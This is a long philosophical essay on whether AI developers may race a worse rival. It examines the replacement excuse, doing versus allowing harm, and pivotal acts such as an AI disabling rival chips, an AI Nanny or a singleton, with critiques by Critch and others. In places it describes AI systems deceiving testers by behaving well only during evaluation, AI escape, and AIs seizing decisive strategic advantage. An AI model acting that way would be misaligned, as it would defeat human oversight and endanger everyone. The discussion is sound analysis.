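### The excuse that someone else will do it

Jonathan Glover examined the older chemist's reasoning in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). He points out that people could defend almost any wrong this way, since somebody will always take a job as a hired killer or a gas chamber attendant. Yet he finds that the excuse is hard to refute if you judge acts by their consequences, as he does.

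Glover first deals with acts that make only a tiny difference. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch. The next week they have moral doubts, so instead of taking a whole bowl of beans, each bandit takes a single bean from each of the hundred bowls. No bandit now does any villager noticeable harm, but the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concludes that when harm is a matter of degree, each person who contributes to it is responsible for a fraction of it. He calls this the principle of divisibility.

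The principle applies to some work on AI. If a hundred engineers together bring a dangerous system forward by 50 days, each is responsible for half a day, even though nobody would notice such a small change. But the principle doesn't settle George's case, because if an equally good engineer would fill the vacancy, the system arrives on the same day whoever does the work.

People often respond by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Vitalik Buterin uses a test of this kind to object to Plan C, and he traces it to the Golden Rule and Kant. Glover reports a problem that the philosopher David Lyons found with such tests. A fair description of George's act has to include that somebody equally qualified would otherwise take the job. If every chemist in exactly that position accepted, the result would be no worse than if each refused and was replaced. Some philosophers avoid this problem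 by leaving other people's behaviour out of the description. Glover replies that a country using that version of the test might disarm alone and be destroyed. He thinks this would be noble, but it would mean giving up consequentialism.

Glover has more hope for side effects. A chemist who refuses weapons work can look for useful research that the person who takes the job might never have done. Refusing on principle may also make the work a little less respectable among colleagues, and it lets the chemist campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Someone who accepts the job and secretly works as slowly as possible has to pretend constantly, and Glover doubts that people can confine such dishonesty to one part of their lives.

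Some side effects reinforce themselves, and Glover calls these spirals. When people stop buying a currency, confidence in it falls and even fewer people buy it. Resignations from AI companies might work the same way, but Glover warns that it is very hard to predict where a spiral will start or how fast it will grow.

He admits that side effects will not always favour refusing. An unknown scientist with a large family and no other prospects may do more good by accepting. When the replacement is certain and worse, a consequentialist should refuse only if the side effects outweigh the extra harm the replacement would do. For one engineer among thousands, that extra harm may be so small that a slight effect on colleagues outweighs it. A company whose withdrawal would raise the risk of disaster from 20 to 40 per cent would need enormous side effects to justify withdrawing, such as persuading the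 rival to stop.

### Harm that people do together

Derek Parfit, an Oxford philosopher, offered another answer with his example of the Harmless Torturers, which the New Statesman retells. An ordinary torturer turns a dial from one to 1,000 and puts a victim in agony. In his variation, a thousand torturers each press a button that turns up the dial of each of a thousand victims by one step. The victims end up in the same agony, but no torturer has made anybody's pain noticeably worse.

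Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, rejected the idea that each participant bears a fixed share of the total harm, so he disagreed with Glover's fractions. He argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if that act alone changes nothing. If two gunmen shoot someone at the same moment and either bullet would have killed, each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway, but the victim would have lived if both had held their fire.

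Two AI companies that both empower unsafe systems are in much the same position as the gunmen, and neither can excuse itself by pointing to the other. The comparison is weaker if the careful company's action stops the rival, because the rival has then only been ready to act. It is weaker still if the rival would have been worse, because a careful company that really halves the risk can say it has done everyone some good, while the second gunman's shot leaves the victim no better off.

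Parfit gave up this answer four years later. In *What We Together Do* (1988), an unfinished draft defending consequentialism, he writes that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to what we do together. If this later view is correct, a consequentialist has to rely on the differences that individual acts make.

*Overdetermination and Obligation* also rejects Parfit's earlier view, but argues that intentions decide whether such acts are permissible. By that standard, a company might act wrongly if it builds a superintelligence to dominate others, but not if it builds the same system to protect them. Rivals can't easily tell which motive a company has, and even its staff may misjudge their own motives.

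Baum (2025), in *Doing Wrong with Others*, asks whether people who all act rightly will always bring about the best results they could achieve together. The standard consequentialist view holds that an act is right if no alternative would have better consequences, which seems to allow everyone to act rightly and still end up with a poor result. In the invented example below, both companies care only about the world, and the figures are the chance of a good outcome for everyone.

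| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 90% | 50% |
| A builds | 50% | 60% |

In this example, a good outcome is least likely when only one developer builds, because nobody can check its power. If both build, the chance of a good outcome is 60 per cent, and either one stopping alone would lower it to 50 per cent. Each is therefore doing the best it can given what the other does, so on the standard view both act rightly, even though the chance would have been 90 per cent if both had stopped.

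Baum tries to close this gap with his own theory, Multi-Agent Consequentialism, while keeping the idea that consequences decide what is right. He argues that the theory closes the gap in a broad class of cases but isn't guaranteed to in another important class. His question also assumes that everybody does what is right, so his work is most useful to developers who would all cooperate if they knew what the others were doing, and less useful to a developer whose rival will act wrongly whatever happens.

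### Doing harm and allowing it

Many non-consequentialist philosophers think doing harm is worse than allowing it, even when the results are the same. In an example by Philippa Foot, rescuers are driving to save five people from a rising tide. It is permissible for them to leave someone elsewhere to die because they have no time to stop, but not to drive over someone trapped on a narrow road to reach the five.

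A developer that empowers an unsafe system does any resulting harm itself. One that holds back while its rival goes ahead at most allows the harm, and the rival's free choice distances it further from that harm. Lawyers often treat someone else's free and deliberate act as breaking the chain of causation. This has limits, since a shopkeeper who sells a gun to a man who has said he will commit murder can't disclaim all responsibility. Unlike the shopkeeper, though, a developer that simply stops hasn't supplied the means of harm.

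However, few leading developers that stopped would merely be allowing a rival to do harm. If the rival learned from the developer's papers and trained on its models' answers, the developer has already helped to create the danger, and pausing does not undo that. Stopping too abruptly could also do harm. If the developer's system is already running a country's cyber defences, switching it off overnight, just as the rival attacks, is closer to causing harm than to failing to prevent it.

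Glover doubts that the distinction matters at all. If Jim refuses, a soldier will shoot the man Jim would have shot, and Glover does not see why this should be so much better. He suspects that a close look at the usual arguments for the distinction would make people more sceptical of it.

#### How much difference the distinction makes

Someone can accept the distinction and still care about outcomes, by counting a disaster they cause as *k* times as bad as an equal disaster they allow. In the first example, the risks were 20 per cent if the developer acts now, 5 per cent if it acts after waiting, and 40 per cent if the rival acts. Suppose acting first stops the rival. If the rival is otherwise certain to go ahead, the developer should act only when

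20*k* < 40

so *k* must be below 2. If the rival is 60 per cent likely to go ahead, holding back leads to a 24 per cent risk of a disaster caused by the rival and a 2 per cent risk of one that the developer causes later. Acting is then better only when 20*k* is less than 24 + 2*k*, which means that *k* must be below about 1.3. So a person who thinks causing a disaster is twice as bad as allowing one has no reason to go first in either case.

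The same person would probably shoot in Jim's place. If Jim refuses, twenty people die instead of one, so *k* would have to be at least 20 to justify refusing. The replacement argument gives much weaker grounds for doing harm than Jim has, unless the rival is many times more dangerous than the careful developer.

In both cases, the people affected seem to have a reason to agree, which helps the careful developer's case. The captive Jim shoots would have died anyway, and if the rival is certain to go ahead, the developer could cut the risk to everyone on Earth from 40 per cent to 20. But Jim's captives are begging him to accept, while nobody has asked the people whose lives a superintelligence would put at risk. Jim can also see the soldiers' rifles, whereas the developer relies on estimates of what its rival will do and how badly.

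### When someone has a duty to prevent harm

When someone's job is to prevent a harm, allowing it can be as bad as causing it. A lifeguard who watches a swimmer drown has done something much worse than a bystander who can't swim. A government has this kind of duty to its citizens. If it could have stopped a hostile state from empowering a superintelligence and didn't, it can't excuse itself by pointing out that the other state made the choice.

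A company has no general duty to protect the world from its competitors, but it may acquire one. If a rival built its system largely by copying the company's models, the company helped create the threat and should help reduce it. Unusual ability might also create a duty. Suppose only one developer has a system that can protect hospitals and power stations from a rival's attack. The developer would find it hard to justify refusing to use the system by saying it was staying out of the matter.

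Even so, a duty to prevent harm does not permit every way of preventing it. A lifeguard may not drown one swimmer to reach another. The developer would have to show that empowering its own system would stop the rival, and that warning the government, sharing safety methods or using a more limited system for defence would not be enough. If its own system might kill the people the developer has a duty to protect, that duty is also a reason not to use the system.

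### The moral dispute of 2026

SURA treats stopping as a moral duty. Under Alexander's definition, which Mowshowitz quotes, employees should quit whether they work on making AI more capable or on alignment, even if they think their company is morally better than its competitors. The distinction between doing and allowing can't easily justify going this far, because an alignment researcher who makes a dangerous system safer is doing something different from a colleague who makes it more powerful, though both may help the company continue.

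Mowshowitz says he is not a deontologist (someone who thinks certain acts are wrong whatever their results), but he thinks building something that might kill everyone looks evil by a deontologist's standards. He only puts the burden of proof on those who carry on, so his rule is a strong presumption rather than an absolute ban. He thinks the case for stopping can also rest on the time that racing uses up and the attention that resignations attract.

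#### Whether there is a rule to break

Alexander considered the deontological argument in an earlier Astral Codex Ten post, *What Deontological Bars?* He starts from the rule against assassinating elected leaders. Someone who thinks a particular assassination would do good is probably mistaken, and even the rare person who is right should refrain, because many more people believe they can foresee this than really can.

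He then looks for a principle to explain which rules bind us. The principle of acting as everyone should act would forbid assassination, but it would also require Ukraine to abolish its army. So he suggests that people may break a rule that has already collapsed if following it would mean cooperating while an enemy took advantage of them. Ukraine may therefore keep its army, but Alexander may not spread misinformation on his blog just because other bloggers do.

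He concludes that supporting an AI company doesn't break such a rule, since many companies and tens of thousands of employees are already building advanced AI. But he notices that the same reasoning would allow someone to become a concentration camp guard in order to be 90 per cent as brutal as the average guard.

His final wording might avoid this result. A person who refuses the job is not cooperating with the other guards while they take advantage, and loses nothing to them by refusing, though the prisoners suffer. Applied to AI, that wording allows a state to protect itself from a rival that could conquer it, but gives a company much less licence to build something dangerous to keep its customers. Alexander admits that it is hard to say when a rule has stopped working, and wonders how much someone must be losing before breaking it is justified.

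*Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs* responds that such a rule binds only people who believe their work is likely to cause great harm. If they don't believe this, critics are just accusing them of being wrong about the risk. Similarly, someone who accidentally drops a glass has not broken a rule against smashing glasses on purpose. One reader objected that a commandment like "thou shalt not kill" helps a community coordinate because it is short and clear, and that exceptions based on people's beliefs would make it nearly useless for that.

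If belief matters in this way, companies whose leaders say that superintelligence might kill everyone would have to stop, while those whose leaders dismiss the danger would be free to continue. The rule would therefore restrain the people most likely to take precautions. A company could also avoid the rule by not investigating the risk, unless the rule includes a duty to investigate.

#### The lesser evil

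Alexander defends supporting the better side in a race by comparing it to other lesser evils. His examples include Ukraine, the Democrats, nuclear deterrence and Twitter, which he hates but stays on because otherwise bad people would dominate public debate. He admits that none of the comparisons is perfect.

Pace thinks these are the wrong comparisons. In one of his own comparisons, the reader governs a country called Goodistan in a world where firing more than 100 nuclear weapons would kill everybody. Badistan is secretly building enough to threaten extinction and seize power. Thirdistan finds out and races to do the same first, intending to disarm Badistan afterwards. Pace asks whether Goodistan should reward or punish Thirdistan if it foils Badistan's plan itself. In another, a social media platform called TwitBook is so addictive that users are dying. Some people build FaceSpace, which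 is just as deadly, and plan to make it safe once everyone has joined.

| Comparison | Could the lesser evil itself kill everyone? | Is the worse side still a threat? |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting for Ukraine | No | Yes |
| Staying on Twitter | No | Yes |
| Keeping nuclear weapons | Yes, in a war | Yes |
| Thirdistan | Yes | No, Goodistan has foiled it |
| FaceSpace | Possibly | Yes |
| A safety company building a doomsday device | Yes | Yes |

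Pace is right that two of Alexander's comparisons leave out the central difficulty. A Ukrainian soldier doesn't risk wiping out humanity by defending a town, and an honest person's posts on Twitter don't kill anyone. Nuclear deterrence is a better comparison, except that a country with nuclear weapons hopes never to use them.

But the Thirdistan story also has a flaw. Badistan's plan has already failed by the time the reader has to judge, so Thirdistan has lost its excuse. The story about Mexican drug cartels has the same problem. These cases are useful for asking what a government should do once it has dealt with the worse group, but not what it should do while that group is still a threat.

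FaceSpace comes closest to Plan C, because its founders intend to get ahead first and fix the danger later. In Pace's example, FaceSpace is as deadly as its competitor, so choosing it has no benefit until the founders make the promised repairs. If FaceSpace killed half as many people, some readers would reluctantly join. Others would still refuse to help build a machine that kills people, which means they reject premise 5 itself.

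### How much a constraint can bear when everyone is at stake

Many people who believe in moral constraints think these constraints give way when enough is at stake. On this threshold view, nobody may torture or kill an innocent person to save two others, but doing so to save a million might be permissible. Since a superintelligence could kill everyone, the threshold may seem easy to reach. In a world of eight billion people, cutting the risk of that from 40 to 20 per cent would prevent 1.6 billion expected deaths. Even a cut of one percentage point would prevent 80 million.

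A threshold is hard to apply here because the careful developer risks the same catastrophe that it hopes to prevent, whereas someone who kills one person to save a million does a small harm to prevent a vast one. If the threshold depends on the number of lives saved, the developer passes it easily. If it depends on how much larger the prevented harm is than the harm done, the developer's ratio is two to one, compared with Jim's twenty to one. The second kind of threshold seems more suitable, because under the first, a developer with a 39 per cent chance of killing everyone could justify going ahead if a rival's chance were 40 per cent.

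Uncertainty makes the threshold harder to reach. If the developer's real risk is 30 per cent instead of 20, the ratio falls from two to about 1.3. If the developer acts and fails to stop the rival, it has only added a second danger. People who hold the threshold view should therefore demand much stronger evidence for the first three premises than a consequentialist would. Even then, they have to explain why an act forbidden at one level of danger becomes permissible just above it, which Alexander could not do for his own rule.

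An absolutist refuses regardless of the numbers. Glover takes the clearest statement of this attitude from Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that a lie may come into the world and even dominate it, but not through him. A developer with this attitude would never empower an AI system that might kill everyone, even if a worse developer were certain to do so next month. The rule does not depend on estimates of a rival's carelessness, so nobody can evade it by exaggerating how careless the rival is. If every developer followed it, none would take the risk.

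Absolutists still have to decide how much risk to forbid. Drivers accept a small chance of killing someone, but a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to about 8,000 expected deaths. If absolutists forbid any risk, they might rule out much ordinary AI research, and if they set a threshold, they need the kind of estimate they hoped to avoid.

Glover's main objection is that people who refuse to do wrong themselves often leave others to suffer for it. He admires those who follow Solzhenitsyn's principle, but thinks we can admire someone's character and still judge that they chose wrongly. His objection is strongest when the rival is certain to act, would be much worse, and would stop if the careful developer went first. An absolutist who grants all of that has to accept a greater chance that everyone dies. Alexander calls doing right in every case, including disarming alone,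 the "Early Christian Strategy", and doubts that people can keep escaping the consequences.

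## Pivotal acts: acting decisively so that everyone can wait

Some of the people who most fear superintelligence would like humanity to wait decades before building it, but they think nobody can wait safely while others are free to build. Several of them concluded that the first careful group to develop powerful AI should use it to stop everyone else from building superintelligence.

### From waiting to stopping others

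Suppose six groups each have a 5 per cent chance of building a dangerous system in any year. The chance that all six hold back for ten years is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5 per cent. If one careful group gives up AI altogether, the chance rises only to about 8 per cent, because the other five carry on. If the careful group could also stop the other five, everybody would have the full ten years.

So the case for caution can become a case for a decisive act. Waiting is valuable because researchers need time to learn how to make AI safe. One group's restraint adds little time, because the least patient of the other groups decides when that time ends. Somebody therefore has to stop the others first, so that everyone, including whoever stopped them, can wait.

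A company trying to win the race hopes to use its superintelligence before anyone else does, while someone who accepts this argument may want nobody to use one for a generation. They don't have to think their rivals are less careful than they are, because six equally careful groups are dangerous if any of them might make a mistake. But they rely heavily on premise 3 of the replacement argument, that acting first prevents what the rivals would do.

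### What makes an act pivotal

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), did the most to develop the idea of pivotal acts. He wrote much of the reference site Arbital, whose entry *Pivotal act* defines them as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later".

The strange timescale is meant to exclude work that is merely useful. Someone with a grant for AI safety might study how driverless cars will affect truckers. They could argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries hostile, and that hostile countries are more likely to race. The definition excludes this study because it would be only one small influence among many.

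Arbital compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck with a few aces until an ace appears. A red ace is a superintelligence that turns out well, and a black ace is one that turns out badly. Dealing 1 per cent more slowly is not pivotal. Raising the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 per cent would be highly desirable, but it is not pivotal either. Changing the aces from 10 per cent red to 90 per cent red would be pivotal. By this standard, a two-year pause is pivotal only if people use it to change the odds a great deal.

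A pivotal act need not be an attack. One of Arbital's examples is an AI that copies fifty human researchers into computers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed. In a single month, they would have more than 800 years to work on alignment. Another is making some people far more intelligent than anyone alive today. Curing cancer or proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, would not qualify, because neither would solve the alignment problem.

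In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky uses the term more narrowly, for a large task that prevents other people from building an AI that destroys the world. Most of the later dispute is about such acts.

### Why a small act would not be enough

Yudkowsky starts from a deadline, roughly estimating that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, followed by weaker and weaker groups. If the most powerful developers all hold back, they postpone the deadline but do not remove it, unless progress in both chips and software stops worldwide.

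Building something harmless does not help either. A sponge is very safe, he remarks, but building one does not stop a careless competitor from destroying the world six months later. The system has to be able to do "some single very large thing". His stock example is destroying all the specialised chips that AI runs on. He says he does not recommend this, and offers it as a mild overestimate of how powerful the system would have to be. He also thinks every real candidate is too shocking to discuss respectably.

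He denies that any act could be both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to work. If people could stop the other builders by themselves, they could do so today. They can't, he argues, because those builders resist and are about equally capable. They would therefore need a system that can do things they couldn't work out how to do themselves, and such a system could also kill everyone. He compares the system to a nuclear reactor core, which stays safe only as long as its design keeps working.

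The developers would also have to succeed on the first attempt. They could practise on weaker systems, but some problems may appear only in stronger ones, such as an AI behaving well to deceive its testers. They also could not rehearse the act itself repeatedly, because the rest of the world would notice.

### The smallest act that would do

Yudkowsky wanted anyone with a superintelligence to ask it to do as little as possible, rather than to fix everything. Arbital's *Minimality principle* advises that the first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan for preventing later AGIs from destroying the world. The danger depends on the kind of thinking the plan requires, rather than how alarming it looks. By this measure, disabling machinery might be safer than persuading every government to cooperate, because persuasion would require the AI to understand and influence human minds.

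The same principle applies to the system's own thinking. Searching for strategies in every field at once is dangerous, even if the system sometimes needs to do it, so designers should make such searches rare and visible to the operators, and require the operators' permission for each one.

Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes a system suited to this approach. The system follows a series of limited orders, each of which it can finish with limited effort. If someone tells it to paint a car pink, it paints one car and stops. The opposite is a "Sovereign", Bostrom's term for an AI that pursues long-term goals on its own initiative.

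A limited system may be safer because it can ask its users questions during a task and needs only enough power for the job. Its makers also only have to describe one task to it, rather than everything people value. Yudkowsky did not think this made the problem easy, and the entry describes the improvement as going from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

In a discussion below the entry, a critic objected that a system that has to consult people about every longer-term decision would be at an enormous disadvantage. This matters if a rival's system does not consult people. The pivotal act would have to finish before rivals could exploit that disadvantage.

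Limiting the system also leaves its users in charge. A team that can order an AI to stop every rival project can later order it to do something else. Arbital calls this moral hazard and notes that it lasts as long as people use the system. With a Sovereign, the temptation comes mainly during development, before its makers have any special power. So a developer that makes its AI more obedient reduces the danger of losing control but increases the danger of misuse.

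The need to stop other builders also continues after a limited task ends. If an AI destroyed the world's AI chips and then switched itself off, factories could make more. This might delay other builders by a few years, but a thirty-year wait would require someone to keep watching.

### The AI Nanny and a single world power

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed giving that job to an AI. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) describes a system somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. It would block dangerous technologies while humanity worked out how to build something greater, then hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Goertzel chose the name "nanny" because a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then leaves.

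His argument begins much like Yudkowsky's. He says nobody can halt the advance of technology, and small groups will be able to do increasing damage that people are too slow to detect. He also gives a version of the replacement argument, predicting that if the United States stopped developing AI, China and Russia would take advantage rather than follow. But he thinks an AI Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could safely transform the world, and he opposes a permanent ban on new technology. In *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), he also considers a Nanny that would prevent runaway AI progress forever.

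The proposal fits badly with the minimality principle because the Nanny would have to watch everyone, understand every new technology and judge human intentions for two centuries. According to the wiki entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that making a Nanny safe would require solving most or all of the problems of making any superintelligence safe. If they are right, the Nanny cannot give people time to solve those problems, because its makers would need the solutions first.

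Goertzel concedes that somebody would have to install the Nanny, either through much closer cooperation between governments or without asking everyone's permission. He also wants the Nanny to avoid anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. A group that installed it without permission might break this rule by doing so.

The political result is a singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and controls major matters such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. It might leave people alone most of the time and step in only to prevent arms races, which is roughly what the defenders of a pivotal act want.

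If a singleton goes bad, though, the whole civilisation goes bad. When one country is badly governed today, its people can emigrate, and its neighbours can overtake it or show its reformers something better. None of these remedies would exist under a singleton, because no country would be outside it. Bostrom adds that surveillance and similar technologies might make a singleton permanent, and that creating one by force could be dangerous if opponents have significant power.

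A group would need a very large lead to impose its will in this way. Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". Readers questioned the idea in an online discussion hosted by Katja Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*. One of them, the AI researcher Paul Christiano, considered a team with a budget of a billion dollars that becomes 10,000 times as productive. It would then be worth about 10 trillion dollars, still a modest fraction of world output. If it became only 1,000 times as productive, it would be smaller than the world's armed forces. He thought such a rich company was more likely to have its property seized than to seize anyone else's, unless AI improved very suddenly and took the world by surprise.

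Christiano was answering another participant, who had argued that a project doesn't need half the world economy if it chooses the right target. That is a fair point about pivotal acts, because they only have to stop other AI projects. Grace thought the United States might have been able to use its early monopoly on atomic bombs to dominate the world, but that a small group inside the project would have found it hard. An AI company would face a similar obstacle, because its own government could take over the system before the company used it.

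### Critch's objections

The best-known criticism is *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch. He reports having met at least a dozen people who seriously thought the first company to build AGI should forcibly shut down the others by sabotage, propaganda or threats. He agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe system eventually. But he denies that the first company should therefore attack the rest.

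He worries most about the harm done by planning such an act, long before anyone carries it out. A company with this plan has to hire people who accept a hostile attitude to the rest of the world. These people will find it hard to cooperate with other institutions in good faith, and those institutions will stop wanting to help.

He also expects trouble inside the company. As it grows, employees know one another less well, and some leave for competitors. New recruits who question the plan look like possible traitors, so colleagues start to distrust each other and managers lose control.

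If the company obtains a powerful system, its staff, including those who joined because they were worried about haste, will feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors can defend themselves or shut the company down. Critch thinks this pressure would make it hard to stop the staff from doing something rash.

Rivals would also react. Employees who leave would talk, and other companies would learn that someone is prepared to invade their property and perhaps hurt them by accident. Critch expects these companies to become more desperate and take more risks. His prediction agrees with Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which teams take fewer precautions the more they fear a rival's victory.

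Critch's main logical objection is that the argument assumes the company must do everything itself. Well before the company has AGI, it will probably have systems with surprising abilities. It can show these to influential outsiders who did not believe such abilities were possible, and who can then help to regulate AI. He says the world, rather than one company, must disallow unsafe projects.

He thinks humanity should develop ways of forcibly disabling computer hardware in an emergency, for example if an AI escapes or an irresponsible country builds one unsafely. But he doesn't want AI companies to hold this power, and he especially doesn't want an AGI to plan or carry out the attack, because it might be deceiving its makers.

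In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch suggests that many people and institutions could reach the same result through many separate acts, which he calls a pivotal process. He admits that this would require solving "a ton of coordination problems" and does not promise that humanity will solve them. He claims only that aiming for it would create safer relations between companies and armed forces than one company's plan to do it alone.

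### Replies to Critch

One reader commented on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* that Critch had asked the wrong question. Any plan for dealing with superintelligence will cause problems, the reader argued, so Critch should have asked whether aiming for a pivotal act makes a catastrophe more or less likely than the alternatives would. Someone could agree that every harm Critch lists is real and still think the slower route is worse.

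Commenters also argued that a single act was more likely to succeed than regulation, because governments had failed to regulate much easier things. Regulation has to reach everyone, because one reckless builder is enough to cause a catastrophe. The more groups that can build a dangerous system, the more likely regulators are to fail to restrain one of them.

This reasoning assumes that each builder must be restrained separately. A rule that limits the supply of advanced chips could restrain all of them at once, which would make the number of builders matter much less. The reply is therefore stronger against separate national laws or company promises than against control of something every builder needs.

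The events of 2026 partly test Critch's hope that outsiders would act once they saw what AI could do. After the break-ins and the company chiefs' call for a slowdown, the White House obtained only a voluntary accord, and talks with China produced no commitment to slow down. Demonstrations did attract the attention of powerful people, but so far those people have not used their power to restrain anyone, and some of Critch's critics had doubted that attention would be enough.

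Others point out that nobody has ever carried out a pivotal act, and they doubt that single heroic deeds solve complicated problems. Defenders reply that nobody has built a superintelligence either, so we can infer little from ordinary history about what one could do. That is true, but we also can't cite history as a reason to expect the act to go as planned.

### What would have to go right

A group that plans a pivotal act needs at least three things to go well. Let *t* be the chance that its system does what its users intend, *w* the chance that the act stops all the other builders, and *u* the chance that the users then handle their power well. If the system behaves but the act fails, suppose that a rival decides the outcome and has a chance *r* of a good one. If the system does not behave, suppose the result is a catastrophe. The chance of a good outcome is then

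*t* × (*wu* + (1 − *w*)*r*)

| *t*, *w* and *u* are each | Careless rival (*r* = 0.50) | Almost hopeless rival (*r* = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| 0.8 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

These figures are invented, but they show how much the case for acting depends on pessimism about everyone else. If the careless rival is certain to go ahead, the act is better than leaving the matter to that rival only if *t*, *w* and *u* are each above about 0.74. Compared with leaving it to the almost hopeless rival, the act looks far better in every row.

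Yudkowsky's view is close to the right-hand column. In *AGI Ruin*, he says he would accept a system that performed a pivotal task with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people, because he thinks everyone is almost certain to die on the present course.

But whatever gives the rival so little chance of success also affects the careful group. If nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, the group's own system is unlikely to be trustworthy. If *t* is 0.1 while *w* and *u* stay at 0.8, the chance of a good outcome is 6.5 per cent, hardly better than the rival's 5. The act is worthwhile only if alignment is hard enough that rivals would fail but easy enough that the careful group would succeed, or if the group has discovered something the rivals lack. In that case, the group could also try giving them the discovery.

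#### Knowing that the system is safe

A mistaken group would make the same calculation with the same confidence. Suppose only one in five systems at this level is trustworthy. The developers' tests pass 95 per cent of the trustworthy systems, but also 20 per cent of the others, because some systems behave well only during testing. Out of 100 systems, 19 trustworthy ones and 16 untrustworthy ones would pass. If a group's system passed, there would be only about a 54 per cent chance that it was trustworthy, below the 74 per cent the group needs against a careless rival.

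The 19 groups and the 16 would have the same test results and the same reasons to act. With better tests that passed only 2 per cent of the untrustworthy systems, a system that passed would be trustworthy about 92 per cent of the time. But a developer with such tests could publish them, which would make its rivals less dangerous too. The unilateralist's curse adds to the risk, since the group most willing to act is likely to be one that has overrated its own system.

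#### Provoking an attack

In the waiting test, the careful actor had a 70 per cent chance of a good outcome if it acted at once and a 90 per cent chance if it prepared first. If the careless rival acted instead, the chance was 50 per cent. If the rival has a 30 per cent chance of moving during the preparation, waiting gives a 78 per cent chance of a good outcome, so the careful actor should prepare first. But if the rival finds out that the actor is preparing to shut it down, and its chance of moving rises to 70 per cent, waiting gives only a 62 per cent chance, and the actor does better to act at once.

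The plan can therefore eliminate the time it was meant to provide. Keeping it secret might prevent this, but Critch is probably right that people who change jobs would reveal it. Secrecy would also keep outsiders from checking whether the system was safe.

The danger is greater between states. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that states have started preventive wars when they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. They criticise Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued in 2024 that the United States should race to stay ahead and then set the terms of an international safety regime. In their view, he seemed to assume that the United States could reach superintelligence without China attacking first, and could then intimidate or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses.

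#### Whether anyone could reverse it

Cautious people object to empowering a superintelligence because the power may be hard to take back. A cautious person who orders one to stop every other AI project in the world has empowered it, and so has taken the step they wanted to postpone.

Defenders of pivotal acts can answer that some acts are easier to undo than others. People could rebuild destroyed chips, and a system that had completed its task could shut down. If this worked, humanity would recover most of its options, including building a superintelligence later with more knowledge. A limited act can therefore more plausibly be called waiting than an AI Nanny that stays in power for 200 years.

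Other effects would last, however. Hospitals, banks and power companies use many of the same chips, and people might die when those services failed. Every government would learn that a private group could override it, and some would prepare to stop it from happening again. Nobody else could make the group give up its system, because the system would be strong enough to stop them. Outsiders would have to rely on the kind of promise that the group's members refused to accept from their rivals.

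### States that threaten sabotage

States can stop a rival without using superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, proposes that states deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project aimed at it. The proposal is called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

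Rendall and colleagues quote the report's warning that officials in a race might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if they could not accept falling behind. A threat of sabotage is supposed to remove this temptation, because a state gains little by racing if it expects its project to be sabotaged. If the threat works, nobody has to carry it out. But it applies to careful and careless states alike, so it would also hinder anyone planning a pivotal act.

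How well it works depends on whether the other side notices in time and can do enough damage. Let *q* be the chance that it does both, *V* the value of success to the state that tries, and *L* its loss if sabotage stops it. The threat deters that state if

*qL* > (1 − *q*)*V*

If rivals have a 60 per cent chance of detecting the project in time and a 50 per cent chance of disabling it, *q* is 0.3. The loss then has to be more than 2.3 times the prize. Losing some data centres might not deter a government that expected to dominate the world. If *q* were 0.9, a loss one-ninth the size of the prize would be enough.

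There are good reasons to doubt that *q* is high. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, and that assessments of them are often wrong. They also think it is unclear whether cyberattacks would work. Strikes on data centres might, but the two leading countries both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over an activity that looks harmless. Many officials still regard superintelligence as science fiction, which makes the threat less believable. On this point, Rendall and colleagues cite Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who titled their 2025 response to the proposal *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

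A threat that usually fails to deter could still start a war. Rendall and colleagues think a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. A large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, whose status China disputes, so a crisis over AI could easily become one over territory.

Clear rules would reduce this danger. A state can avoid sabotage only if it knows which projects its rivals would sabotage and can show that it has none. That would require an agreed limit and some form of inspection, and two states that had both would be close to a treaty. Deterrence might then be more useful for enforcing an agreement than as a substitute for one.

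### From pivotal acts to an international ban

MIRI no longer counts on a pivotal act. From about 2017, its researchers worked towards a "minimal aligned AGI" that could perform one. By the end of 2020, MIRI had admitted that this programme had largely failed. Since 2023, it has prioritised policy and public communication, aiming for an international halt to progress towards AI smarter than people.

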